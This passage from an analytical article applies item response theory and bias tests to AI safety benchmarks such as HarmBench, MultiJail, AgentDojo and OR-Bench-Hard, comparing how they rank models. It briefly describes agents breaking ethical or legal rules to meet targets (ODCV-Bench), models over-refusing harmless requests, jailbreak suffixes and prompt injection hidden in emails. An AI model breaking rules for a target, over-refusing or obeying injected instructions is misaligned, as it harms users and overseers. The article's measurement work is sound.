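| Three traits, discriminations vary | 0.258 |
| Seven traits, discriminations vary | 0.255 |

The floor is a minimum chance of passing that even the weakest model has. The three traits correspond to the standard, contextual and copyright items. The seven traits correspond to HarmBench's subject categories, such as cybercrime and misinformation.

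The best one-trait model scores 0.322 and the three-trait model 0.258, which means the geometric mean probability given to the correct outcome rises from 72% to 77%. The three-trait model scored better in all five splits. However, each split holds out individual answers, and every AI model appears in both parts, so this consistency doesn't show that the result would hold for AI models outside the 81.

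The 0.470 in the second row is suspicious. A model that lets discriminations vary should fit the training data at least as well as one that holds them equal, because equal discriminations are a special case. Yet this model fits even the training data worse than the simpler one, so the software probably failed to find good parameter values. Stewart and colleagues sensibly use the 0.322 as their main comparison. The equal-discrimination rows, where fitting is less likely to fail, show almost the same gain from adding traits, from 0.330 to 0.263.

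One trait is too few, but it explains a lot. Item parameters and a single trait are enough to reduce the forecaster's 0.63 to 0.322, and the other two traits add a further reduction about a fifth as large. Stanford AIMS Lab fitted the simplest one-trait model to the same leaderboard data and reports an AUC of 0.924 on hidden answers. This means a randomly chosen pass has a higher predicted chance of passing than a randomly chosen failure 92% of the time.

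The number of traits is also uncertain. When Stewart and colleagues let every item depend on every trait, models with two to ten traits all scored about 0.28. They prefer the three-trait model to the seven-trait model because the latter has 324 more parameters and predicts only slightly better.

### The copyright items

In the three-trait model, the standard and contextual traits correlate at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlates at only 0.451 with the standard trait and 0.603 with the contextual one. How well an AI model refuses dangerous requests therefore only loosely predicts how it will do on the copyright items.

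Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. Mazeika and colleagues had found no relation between a model's size and its resistance to attacks for most requests, but the largest models reproduced more copyrighted text, perhaps because smaller ones hadn't memorised it. A model that hasn't memorised a song's lyrics can fail to reproduce them even if it is no more likely to refuse.

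Copyright items make up a quarter of the benchmark, which is enough to decide a ranking. Suppose model A passes 95% of standard items, 90% of contextual items and 60% of copyright items, while model B passes 90%, 85% and 90%. B scores higher overall (89% to 85%), but A scores higher when the copyright items are excluded (93% to 88%).

Stewart and colleagues also removed the copyright items to see whether one trait would then be enough. Two traits still predicted better than one in all five new splits, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the gain is less than a quarter as large and the one-trait model is of the kind that fitted the full data so badly. Stewart and colleagues say this result doesn't establish two distinct attributes.

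For the remaining items, a single refusal score may be a reasonable approximation. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, using 296 HarmBench items that apparently exclude the copyright ones. Models' estimated traits on HarmBench correlated at 0.89 with those on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests with a different judge. Such a high correlation would be unlikely if the standard and contextual items measured something specific to HarmBench.

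### Thirteen flagged items

For the DIF test, Stewart and colleagues decided in advance to compare only developers with at least eight models. That left OpenAI with 21 and Anthropic with 11. The procedure had four steps:

1. Estimate each model's tendency to refuse from all 398 items, and sort the models into three ability bands.
2. For each item, compute the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio for OpenAI's models against Anthropic's.
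3. Simulate 5,000 response matrices from the fitted IRT model, in which the developer makes no difference, and compute the odds ratios again for each one.
4. Find the most extreme odds ratio in each simulated matrix. Flag a real item only if its odds ratio is more extreme than 95% of these.

The last step limits false alarms. If each of the 398 items were tested at a 5% cut-off, about 20 would look unfair by chance alone. The stricter cut-off reduces the chance of even one false flag to about 5%, provided the fitted model is right.

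The test flagged 13 items. A second method, which uses each model's estimated trait instead of sorting models into bands, flagged 17. Stewart and colleagues then repeated the test within each item type. They compared models with similar standard scores on the standard items, and did the same for the contextual and copyright items, which left only one item flagged.

| Models matched on | Items tested | Flags, strict cut-off | Flags, separate cut-off for each item | Expected by luck with separate cut-offs |
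|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 398 | 13 | 94 | 20 |
| Standard items | 199 | 0 | 27 | 10 |
| Contextual items | 99 | 1 | 16 | 5 |
| Copyright items | 100 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

The one remaining flag could easily be luck, since three separate tests, each with a 5% chance of a false flag, have about a 14% chance of producing at least one. But the fourth column shows that some developer differences remained. With separate cut-offs, the number of flagged items fell from 94 to 50, still two and a half times the number expected by luck. Nearly all of the excess is among the standard and contextual items. Matching on subject category instead left two strict flags, both in cybercrime.

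With so few models, a strict cut-off can detect only very large biases. On an average item, about three of the 21 OpenAI models and one of the 11 Anthropic models fail. The models are also closely related. Anthropic's 11 include two models that each appear twice, with and without extended reasoning, and OpenAI's 21 include three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. If one version responds oddly to an item, related versions probably do too, which can look like a difference between developers. Stewart and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the number of flags.

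### Closed and open models

Stewart and colleagues also compared 48 closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with 33 whose weights are mostly open to download. The closed models passed 77.6% of items on average and the open ones 50.7%. Despite this 27-point gap, no item exceeded the strict cut-off.

This isn't a contradiction, because DIF concerns models with the same level of the trait. *Score‐based tests for parameter instability in ordinal factor models* uses the term "impact" for a difference between groups in the trait itself. Suppose an item has the same pass rate for closed and open models in every ability band:

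| Ability band | Closed models | Open models | Pass rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 18 | 30% |
| Middle | 16 | 11 | 65% |
| High | 23 | 4 | 95% |

Overall, 73% of the closed models pass, compared with 50% of the open ones. The whole gap arises because a larger share of the closed models is in the high band. The odds ratio within each band is 1, so the item has no DIF.

The audit contains the opposite case too. OpenAI's and Anthropic's averages differ by only 2.3 points, yet the comparison between them produced 13 flags.

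The 27-point gap may not be entirely a difference in the tendency to refuse, even though the test flagged no items. As with any DIF test, a bias that affected all items equally would look like a difference in the trait. The closed group also includes both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so an item that favours one and disadvantages the other could look fair on average. With separate cut-offs for each item, 16 of the 100 copyright items still differed between closed and open models after matching on copyright scores, compared with about five expected by chance.

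### Why the flags mostly disappeared

Stewart and colleagues find their results consistent with the explanation that the single score mixes unlike behaviours. Suppose P's models pass 90% of standard and contextual items and 70% of copyright items, while Q's pass 80% and 100%, respectively. Both average 85%, so a test that matches models on total score counts them as equal. P's models then appear better on the first two types and much worse on copyright, and the test may flag items of every type. If the test instead matches models on their copyright score when checking the copyright items, the difference can disappear, because no individual item was faulty.

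Psychometricians have known about this problem for decades. In *An Investigation of the Effects of Conditioning on Two Ability Estimates*, Mazor (1993) warned that when groups differ on several abilities, matching on the total score can make those differences look like DIF. According to *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data*, when items fall into separate subscales, DIF analysis is usually run on each one. The audit in effect did this.

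But the flags would also disappear if a whole item type were unfair to one developer. Suppose that long background material makes the judges stricter towards Q's style of refusal, and that this lowers the scores of Q's models by the same amount on every contextual item. The test would then match Q's models with P's models that refuse less, and the contextual items would look fair within these pairs because the matching score comes from the same biased items. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that genuine developer differences are absent. Anchor items could help, but Stewart and colleagues doubted that 21 and 11 models were enough to choose them reliably.

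Two technical factors may also have contributed to the drop from 13 flags to 1. First, the trait estimates for the single score probably came from the two-parameter model that scored 0.470. If so, the first test may have matched the models badly and drawn its cut-off from a poor simulation, which may have produced some of the 13 flags. Second, the smaller sets of items may have changed the test's sensitivity. A good control would be to split the 398 items at random into sets of 199, 99 and 100 and run the test again. If mixed behaviours caused the flags, most should remain, since each random set would still contain all three types. If the flags disappeared anyway, the item types would explain much less of the drop than they seem to.

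Mixing probably explains a good part of the original flags. The copyright items clearly behave differently, and with separate cut-offs, the number of flags for those items fell to near chance level. For the standard and contextual items, the evidence is consistent with real differences between the developers, unfair items, or both.

### Ranking two models from different developers

Stewart and colleagues didn't rank the 81 models again without the flagged items, or separately by item type, so their study doesn't show how many pairs of models would change places.

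The 13 flagged items are 3.3% of the 398. Even if all 13 favoured the same developer, and one model passed them all while its rival failed them all, they would move the gap between the two models by only 3.3 points. That could reverse a near tie, or even the 2.3-point difference between the two developers' averages. It couldn't account for the 6-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although smaller biases in unflagged items could add to the effect.

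The mix of item types could matter more. Since copyright items are a quarter of the benchmark, a 24-point difference on those items alone would produce a 6-point gap overall. The published scores, 0.98 for GPT-5 and 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, don't show whether GPT-5 refuses more dangerous requests or only reproduces less copyrighted text. Separate scores for the three item types would show which is true and whether the ranking depends on the mix.

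Results from Kaiyom and colleagues show that HarmBench rankings of models from different developers can reverse when the prompts change. They tested nine models on plain requests and on the same requests with an added string of text that means nothing to people but can make a model comply. Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the plain requests (0.913 to 0.849) but lower with the added text (0.625 to 0.765). Seven of the 36 pairs of models changed order, including five pairs with models from different developers, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.61. Some of these reversals are near ties, but Claude 3 Haiku's score fell 29 points and GPT-4o mini's only 8, so the attack affected Claude 3 Haiku more. We can't tell from the scores whether this reflects a separate trait, such as resistance to attacks, or a weakness to this particular kind of text.

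## Item bias by model family and by language

The HarmBench audit covered 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, so it could detect only very large biases. Two other studies have far more data. One uses up to 5,000 models per benchmark, and the other tests about 100 models in up to eleven languages. Both studies use capability rather than safety benchmarks, where a pass is a correct answer, so their percentages don't apply to refusal scores. But they include enough models to show how biased items affect a ranking.

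### Estimating family DIF

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang reanalysed five benchmarks. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro contain exam questions in many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a set of reasoning tasks. In HellaSwag, the model chooses how a passage continues, and in WinoGrande, it chooses what a pronoun refers to. Zheng and Yang sorted the models by name into five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. They also recorded each model's owner, meaning whoever uploaded it, because many people publish their own versions of the same base model.

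HarmBench items of unlike kinds looked biased when the test matched models on a single score. Zheng and Yang try to avoid this by adjusting for many abilities at once. For each model and item, they fit:

logit of passing = ability term + item easiness + family effect

A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A pass rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and a logit of 0. Logits of −1, 1 and 2 correspond to pass rates of 27%, 73% and 88%. Logits suit this kind of equation because they can take any value, whereas a pass rate can't go above 100%.

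The ability term is the model's level on each ability multiplied by how much the item depends on that ability, summed over all abilities. The researchers chose the number of abilities by checking how well different numbers predicted held-out answers, without using the family labels. They used 8 for WinoGrande and 128 for BBH and MMLU. The family effect is what remains after accounting for the model's abilities and the item's easiness. If Qwen models pass an item more often than these predict, Qwen's effect on that item is positive. The item's DIF is the difference between the highest and lowest family effects. An item with effects of +0.4 for Qwen, −0.3 for Llama and values in between for the others has a DIF of 0.7 logits.

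### Rescoring the models on the least biased items

Zheng and Yang then asked whether the ranking would survive without the items that had the most family DIF:

1. Split the owners into two halves, keeping all of an owner's models together.
2. Estimate family DIF from the models in one half. Sort the items into groups by subject and easiness, and keep the half of each group with the lowest DIF.
3. Weight the remaining items so that each group counts as much as before. If a group of 40 easy physics items shrinks to 20, each one counts double.
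4. Score the models in the other half on these items, and compare their order with the order on the full benchmark.
5. Swap the halves and repeat.

The researchers ranked each owner's models on items selected without using those models. For the ranking, they kept one model per owner and family, which left between 204 and 673 models per benchmark.

Removing half of a benchmark changes some rankings even if no item is biased, because a shorter test is noisier. To measure this effect, the researchers drew 1,000 random subtests, each with the same number of items from every group as the low-DIF version and the same weights. Any reversals in the low-DIF version beyond the rate in these subtests therefore can't come from its length, mix of subjects or approximate difficulty.

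| Benchmark | Kendall's tau, full against low-DIF | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random subtests (median) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | +28.6 |
| BBH | 0.915 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | +16.9 |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | +24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | +19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

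The overall rankings changed little. Tau stayed between 0.900 and 0.948, and only 2.5 to 4.2% of all pairs from different families reversed. Near ties, defined here as pairs of models from different owners and families that score within one percentage point of each other, were much less stable. In four of the five benchmarks, 30.9 to 47.1% of them reversed, which is 16.9 to 28.6 percentage points more than on the random subtests. On MMLU-Pro the rate is close to 50%, so knowing which of two near-tied models leads on the full benchmark barely helps predict which leads on the low-DIF items.

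The effect isn't confined to near ties. Among all MMLU-Pro pairs up to five points apart, 23.6% reversed, against 4.5% on random subtests.

WinoGrande shows no excess at either distance. It has only 1,267 items, while the others have between 5,761 and 14,042, and cutting it in half at random already reverses a third of its near ties. Its items do have stable family DIF, so item bias can be stable without showing up in the ranking. Family effects estimated separately in the two halves of owners correlate at about 0.47 for WinoGrande, far more than chance would produce.

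### How much of this is about families

Near-tied models from the same family but different owners reversed more often on the low-DIF items than on random subtests, by 10.2 to 10.5 points in the four affected benchmarks. Family bias cannot explain this excess, because it would affect both models equally. The low-DIF items must also differ from the rest in some way unrelated to family, perhaps in the abilities they require. For pairs from different families, the excess was another 6.7 to 18.0 points larger, and only this difference is evidence of family bias. Zheng and Yang added this comparison after seeing their main results, so it is weaker evidence than the table.

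No model family gains consistently from low-DIF scoring. Gemma models gained 2.0 points on average on MMLU, but the same models lost 0.5 points on HellaSwag. Every family's average shift changed sign at least once across the benchmarks. The results therefore don't support the idea that benchmarks in general favor one family, such as Llama, and no single correction for model family would work on every leaderboard.

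The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers adjust for ability. A different fitting method cut the excess from 24.4 to 9.2 points on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BBH, though the excess was still beyond chance in the same four benchmarks. The effect seems real, but I would put little weight on any particular percentage.

### Items that change difficulty in translation

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard gave the same models the same questions in different languages, so the groups are languages and every model belongs to all of them. They tested 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 arithmetic problems in eleven languages, and 103 on a version of MMLU with 400 questions in seven languages. All were open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

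Most models do worse in Swahili than in English, but an item shows DIF only if it is harder or easier in Swahili than that general drop would predict. The researchers estimated each item's difficulty separately in each language. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors to align each language's scale with the English one, then measured how far the difficulty of each remaining item had shifted relative to English.

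On average, 48.3% of the MGSM items and 31.8% of the MMLU items moved significantly. The rate varied widely by language, from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili on MMLU, and peaked at 63% in Swahili and Telugu on MGSM.

The average absolute shift across all tested items was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. If a model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly in English, a translation that makes the item 1.14 logits harder lowers that chance to 24%, and one that makes it 1.50 logits harder lowers it to 18%. Dhar and colleagues put the average change at about 22 percentage points, or 38 for the flagged items. The 22-point average is smaller than the 26- and 32-point drops in these examples because very large shifts add little once the pass rate is near 0 or 100%. The MMLU shifts are larger than the MGSM ones, but fewer are significant, so part of their size is probably estimation error.

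### Why so many biased items can leave the order alone

The study groups languages by how similarly the models rank in them, but it doesn't report how many models change rank between languages. On MGSM, Swahili and Telugu differ from the other languages both in which items are hard and in which models do well. On MMLU, Swahili is grouped with the European languages by model ranking, although it has by far the most DIF.

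A translation that makes an item harder makes it harder for every model. Half of the MMLU items could therefore shift in difficulty without changing the models' expected order, as long as a single trait drives the scores. Family DIF can change that order because it favours one model over another on the same item.

Even then, most of the bias may cancel. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and 400 of them each favour one of two models by 10 percentage points. The typical effect on the gap between the two scores is only 0.2 points if the direction varies at random from item to item, but 4 points if all 400 favour the same model. Even ten items that one model passes and the other fails only because of bias move the gap by 1 point, which is enough to reverse any smaller lead. The same data can therefore produce a tau above 0.9 and close to random results among the near ties.

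The percentage of biased items is therefore a poor guide to whether a ranking is safe to use. An evaluator needs to know whether the bias differs between the models being compared, whether it adds up in one direction, and how far apart the scores are.

### Safety rankings by language

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran a DIF analysis on a multilingual safety benchmark. MultiJail has 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. The researchers put them to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four settings of randomness, which gave 61 configurations and 1.9 million responses. Their equation separates the shared changes from the model-specific ones:

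logit of a safe answer = discrimination × [(model's safety + model-by-language term) − (prompt hardness + language difficulty + prompt-by-language term)]

The prompt-by-language term is DIF. Within one language, prompt hardness, language difficulty and DIF are the same for every model, so under this equation only the model-by-language term can change the expected order of two models between languages.

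That term mattered because models differed in which language they were least safe in. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, including all 16 of xAI's Grok and all four of DeepSeek's. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, which fits earlier work suggesting that models would be least safe in languages with little training data. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Failure to understand Bengali doesn't seem to explain this gap, since a separate check classed only 2.2% of Grok's answers in English and three low-resource languages as failures to understand, and correcting for these changed the rates by less than one point.

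The overall order was still fairly stable. The model-by-language term is zero in the reference language, so the fitted safety levels describe the models in that language. Zhang and colleagues first used English as the reference, then refitted the equation nine times, once with each of the other languages as the reference, which in effect gives a ranking for each language. The average Spearman correlation between these rankings, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.88, where 1 means identical rankings.

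They also found that 43% of the configurations moved ten or more places when ranked by the fitted trait instead of by raw failure rate pooled over all languages. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because each model appears up to four times and its configurations behave alike, so moving ten places can mean overtaking only three models.

Naphade (2026), in *AIR-BENCH Live*, gives scores for 14 models on harmful prompts in English and over four languages together (English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese). Each language supplies a quarter of the prompts, so the average for the other three follows from the two published figures, to within about a point. The middle of the table looks like this, with higher scores safer:

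| Model | English | All four languages | Other three languages (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash drops from sixth place in English to joint tenth overall. Of the 91 pairs among the 14 models, six reverse between the English and four-language columns, and tau is about 0.84. Only one of those six pairs had English scores within a point of each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash leads DeepSeek V3.2 by 16 points in English but trails it by about 4 in the calculated column for the other languages. A buyer in Brazil who relied on the English scores would pick the wrong one of these two models.

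The top four models and the last-place model keep their ranks. However, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tie for first only because their developers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so their scores measure the filters.

Reversals also appear when prompts are written for each country. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses separate attacks for ten countries, such as a fraud based on South Korea's lump-sum housing deposits. GPT-5.4 resisted more of them than Gemini 3.1 Pro in South Korea, Germany and the United Arab Emirates, and fewer in the other seven countries. In South Korea, attacks succeeded 45% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 62% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Japan, the rates were 58% and 39%. But the language, the country and the prompts all change together, so nobody can tell from these scores which of them causes the reversal.

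*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) comes closer to isolating one cause by comparing translated prompts with versions adapted to the local culture. On HarmBench, the adapted prompts were less successful against five of seven leading open models, but more successful against Apertus-8B and a version of Olmo. Switching from translated to adapted prompts may therefore raise some models' safety scores and lower others'.

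### When DIF reflects the subject matter

A flagged item isn't necessarily unfair. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained a language model to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 school test items in English and mathematics. Many of the words it picked out were terms from the subject being tested, such as "summarize" and "equation". Words that favoured girls tended to appear in writing tasks, probably because girls write better than boys with the same total score, while boys do better on the rest of the test. Writing tasks are the minority, so they are the ones flagged. Removing those tasks would leave out part of what the test is supposed to cover.

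The same could be true of model families. If a benchmark's few mathematics items showed DIF because Qwen models were better at mathematics, dropping those items would hide a real strength. Adjusting for up to 128 abilities should remove much of this DIF, but evidence suggests that some remains. Families still had strong and weak subjects after the adjustment, and the direction of these effects held up in the other half of the owners in 58 of 60 checks. Zheng and Yang also tried to replace each low-DIF item with another that draws on nearly the same abilities. Under a strict definition of similarity, they found only one such pair in all of MMLU. Without suitable replacements, they couldn't separate family bias from a change in the abilities tested.

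They therefore don't present the low-DIF ranking as fairer. When two nearly tied models swap places, neither order is correct by default. The swap shows only that their order depends on which legitimate-looking items the benchmark includes.

Mistranslation is sometimes an obvious cause of DIF in translated safety prompts. The MultiJail item with the largest DIF is a request for help hot-wiring a car, which was mistranslated into Bengali as a question about how to warm a car up. Only 43% of answers to the Bengali version counted as safe, probably because many models answered a question that had become harmless. This item should be removed. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the items with the most extreme DIF, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in DIF overall.

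In other cases, evaluators need to decide what the benchmark is for. Native speakers reviewed 30 prompts with extreme DIF and flawless translations, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One is a request for a person's US Social Security number, which means little to most Bengali speakers. An evaluator testing whether a model protects Americans' data in every language should keep this prompt, while one testing how the model treats requests that people in Bangladesh actually make should replace it.

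HarmBench's copyright items raise the same problem. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama 3.1 8B in English and five other languages. The model reproduced song lyrics on request in English but not in Yoruba, because it can't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Counting those failures as safe behaviour would have made the model look safer in Yoruba. On the remaining items, it gave no unsafe answers to the 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers to the 375 prompts in the other languages.

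## Safety benchmarks that rank the same models differently

A translated benchmark keeps its items, so researchers can check whether each one has changed in difficulty. Separate benchmarks rarely share items, so researchers can't compare their loadings or intercepts. They can only test the configural question, whether benchmarks labelled "safety" measure the same trait, by looking at how scores vary together across models. If one trait drives the scores, a model that does well on one benchmark should usually do well on the others.

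### Twelve models on four agent benchmarks

In May 2026, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reported the results of twelve models on four benchmarks:

- AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks. The researchers used 50 of them, with GPT-5.4 as the judge.
- AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. The researchers used 250 AgentDojo cases and 50 from InjecAgent.
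- ODCV-Bench pushes an agent to meet a performance target and records whether it breaks ethical, legal or safety rules to do so. It has 40 scenarios in two versions each, and a panel of four judges.

The percentages of unsafe results for seven of the models were:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
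| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 50 | 0 | 39 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92 | 42 | 16 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are among the safest models on AgentHarm but have the worst possible score on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 is the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

### Kendall's W

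Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, measures agreement among several rankings, whereas Kendall's tau compares only two. Here each benchmark ranks eleven models from 1 (safest) to 11, leaving out Llama 4 Maverick, which has no AgentHarm score. A model's total is the sum of its four ranks. Perfect agreement would give totals of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 44, while every total would be 24 if the benchmarks' differences cancelled out completely. W is the variance of the actual totals divided by their variance under perfect agreement, so it runs from 0 to 1.

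W is closely related to the average correlation between rankings. Take m rankings and scale each to a variance of 1. The variance of their sum is m + m(m − 1)r, where r is the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of rankings. Under perfect agreement r is 1 and the variance is m². Dividing one by the other gives the formula in Legendre (2005), *Species Associations*, a study that used W to find groups of mites that live together:

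W = (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

For four rankings, W is (1 + 3r) / 4, where r is the average correlation between pairs of rankings. Unrelated rankings have an average correlation of about 0, so their W is about 0.25. The agent study reports a W of 0.10, so the average correlation is (4 × 0.10 − 1) / 3 = −0.2. Taken at face value, this means that models ranked higher on one benchmark tend to rank slightly lower on the others.

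The reported p-value is 0.94, so about 94% of random sets of rankings would agree at least this well. As Legendre explains, the test checks only for agreement, so a high p-value means that no agreement was detected. This doesn't establish that the benchmarks measure independent things.

The published scores give a higher Kendall's W than the paper reports. The squared differences between the models' rank totals and their mean of 24 add up to 267. Perfect agreement would give 1,760, so W is 0.15. The usual correction for ties raises it to 0.19, with a p-value of about 0.67. Unrelated rankings would produce a similar W.

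### Ties and small samples

Two of the four benchmarks barely distinguish between these models. On InjecAgent, ten of the eleven tie at zero, and Grok 4.20 comes last because it failed one of 50 cases. The researchers had already chosen the harder version of the attack because the basic one left most models near zero. On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks below GPT-5.4 because of one task, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap for all models except Grok. Ties and noise pull correlations towards zero, so W could be low even if all four benchmarks measured the same trait.

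The number of models is also small. With eleven models and four rankings, W has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.28 between rankings. Legendre found in simulations that the standard version of the test is too strict when there are few rankings, so it can miss even some agreement above that level.

Small samples can also produce false conflicts. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

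Chance can't explain the AgentDojo results, however. Grok's 40% has a confidence interval of 34 to 46%, far from GPT-5.4's 100%. AgentDojo also ranks the models consistently across its own settings. In the four settings with enough data, which include banking and travel, Kendall's tau between the rankings ranged from 0.76 to 0.92.

### AgentDojo's scale may be upside down

AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, yet three models fell for every attack in AgentDojo and none of the 50 in InjecAgent. The researchers say these are highly capable agents that follow all instructions, including injected ones, but that doesn't explain why they ignored the injections in InjecAgent. The attacks in AgentDojo may be more convincing.

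Another possibility is a scoring error. The researchers calculated the rate of successful attacks as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction would make the safest models appear the least safe. The consistency across settings doesn't rule this out, because the same error would invert the scores in every setting.

Reversing the AgentDojo column in the published scores raises W from 0.19 to 0.56, with a p-value of about 0.01. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would then be among the safest models on all four benchmarks, and Grok would be last on all four.

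Reading a few dozen of the AgentDojo transcripts would show whether the agents obeyed the attackers. Until someone does that, this comparison is weak evidence that agent-safety benchmarks measure different traits.

### Fifty-six benchmarks grouped by concept

In a much larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues tested whether benchmarks said to measure the same concept agree. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with one of eleven concepts. Four were capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven concerned safety, such as refusal and bias. The researchers dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable and calculated Spearman correlations between the other 48.

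Benchmarks for the same capability ranked the models fairly consistently. Benchmarks for the same safety concept agreed much less, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. For refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising harmful content), many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. The gap in average correlation between capability and safety benchmarks was wider among models released since October 2024 (0.38) than among older ones (0.21), so the inclusion of weak older models doesn't explain it.

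Desai and colleagues warn against reading low correlations as a sign of badly built benchmarks. Bias, for example, may consist of several tendencies that don't correlate, and two good tests of different tendencies would then rank models differently.

High correlations don't prove good measurement either. Reasoning benchmarks correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with each other, so they may all reflect general ability. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, on a capability leaderboard with more than 4,000 models, a general ability plus a specific one for each benchmark described the results well.

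General ability also affects some safety scores. In BBQ, one of the five datasets in HELM Safety, a model may read only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then have to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons poorly. In the study, BBQ accuracy had a correlation with reasoning benchmarks that was on average 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ accuracy by improving its reasoning.

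The design of a benchmark also matters. The correlation between race-bias and gender-bias scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the correlation between gender-bias scores from two different benchmarks. Desai and colleagues also report that sharing a language-model judge predicts agreement between benchmarks better than measuring the same concept does. However, the effects of judge and concept are almost impossible to separate in that comparison, because all the judge-scored benchmarks test refusal and only one refusal benchmark uses another format.

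### Three traits behind eight benchmarks

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied item response theory to the question. They collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and used the 134 with complete scores to look for shared traits. They first estimated each model's latent trait on each benchmark separately, then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying traits that can reproduce the correlations between the eight estimates.

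| Number of traits | Variance explained | CFI |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | – |
| Two | 69% | 0.88 |
| Three | 77% | 0.97 |

A single trait fits the data badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32 where researchers usually want less than 0.06. With three traits, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, the fit passes the usual CFI threshold of 0.95. Refusal strictness is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but correlates with contextual harm at 0.65. Some other criteria favour two traits, so the team treats only "at least two" as firmly established.

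Some of what looks like a separate trait in these three groups may be a difference between judges. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, but only three of those five are in the strictness group. The other two are AdvBench, which is grouped with Health-ORSC, a test of health questions, and Do-Not-Answer, which is grouped with TruthfulQA. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks judged by phrase matching, while Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA each use a specialised scoring program. All the benchmarks judged by language models are in the strictness group. Rescoring the AdvBench answers with a language model would test whether the judge explains the grouping. If AdvBench then joined HarmBench's group, "contextual harm" would be largely an effect of the scoring.

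### Refusal and over-refusal

The clearest conflict is between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing, and OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises it. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a model passes by answering them. Among the 134 models, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores each correlated with OR-Bench-Hard scores at between −0.77 and −0.67, so models that score higher on either of the first two tend to score lower on OR-Bench-Hard.

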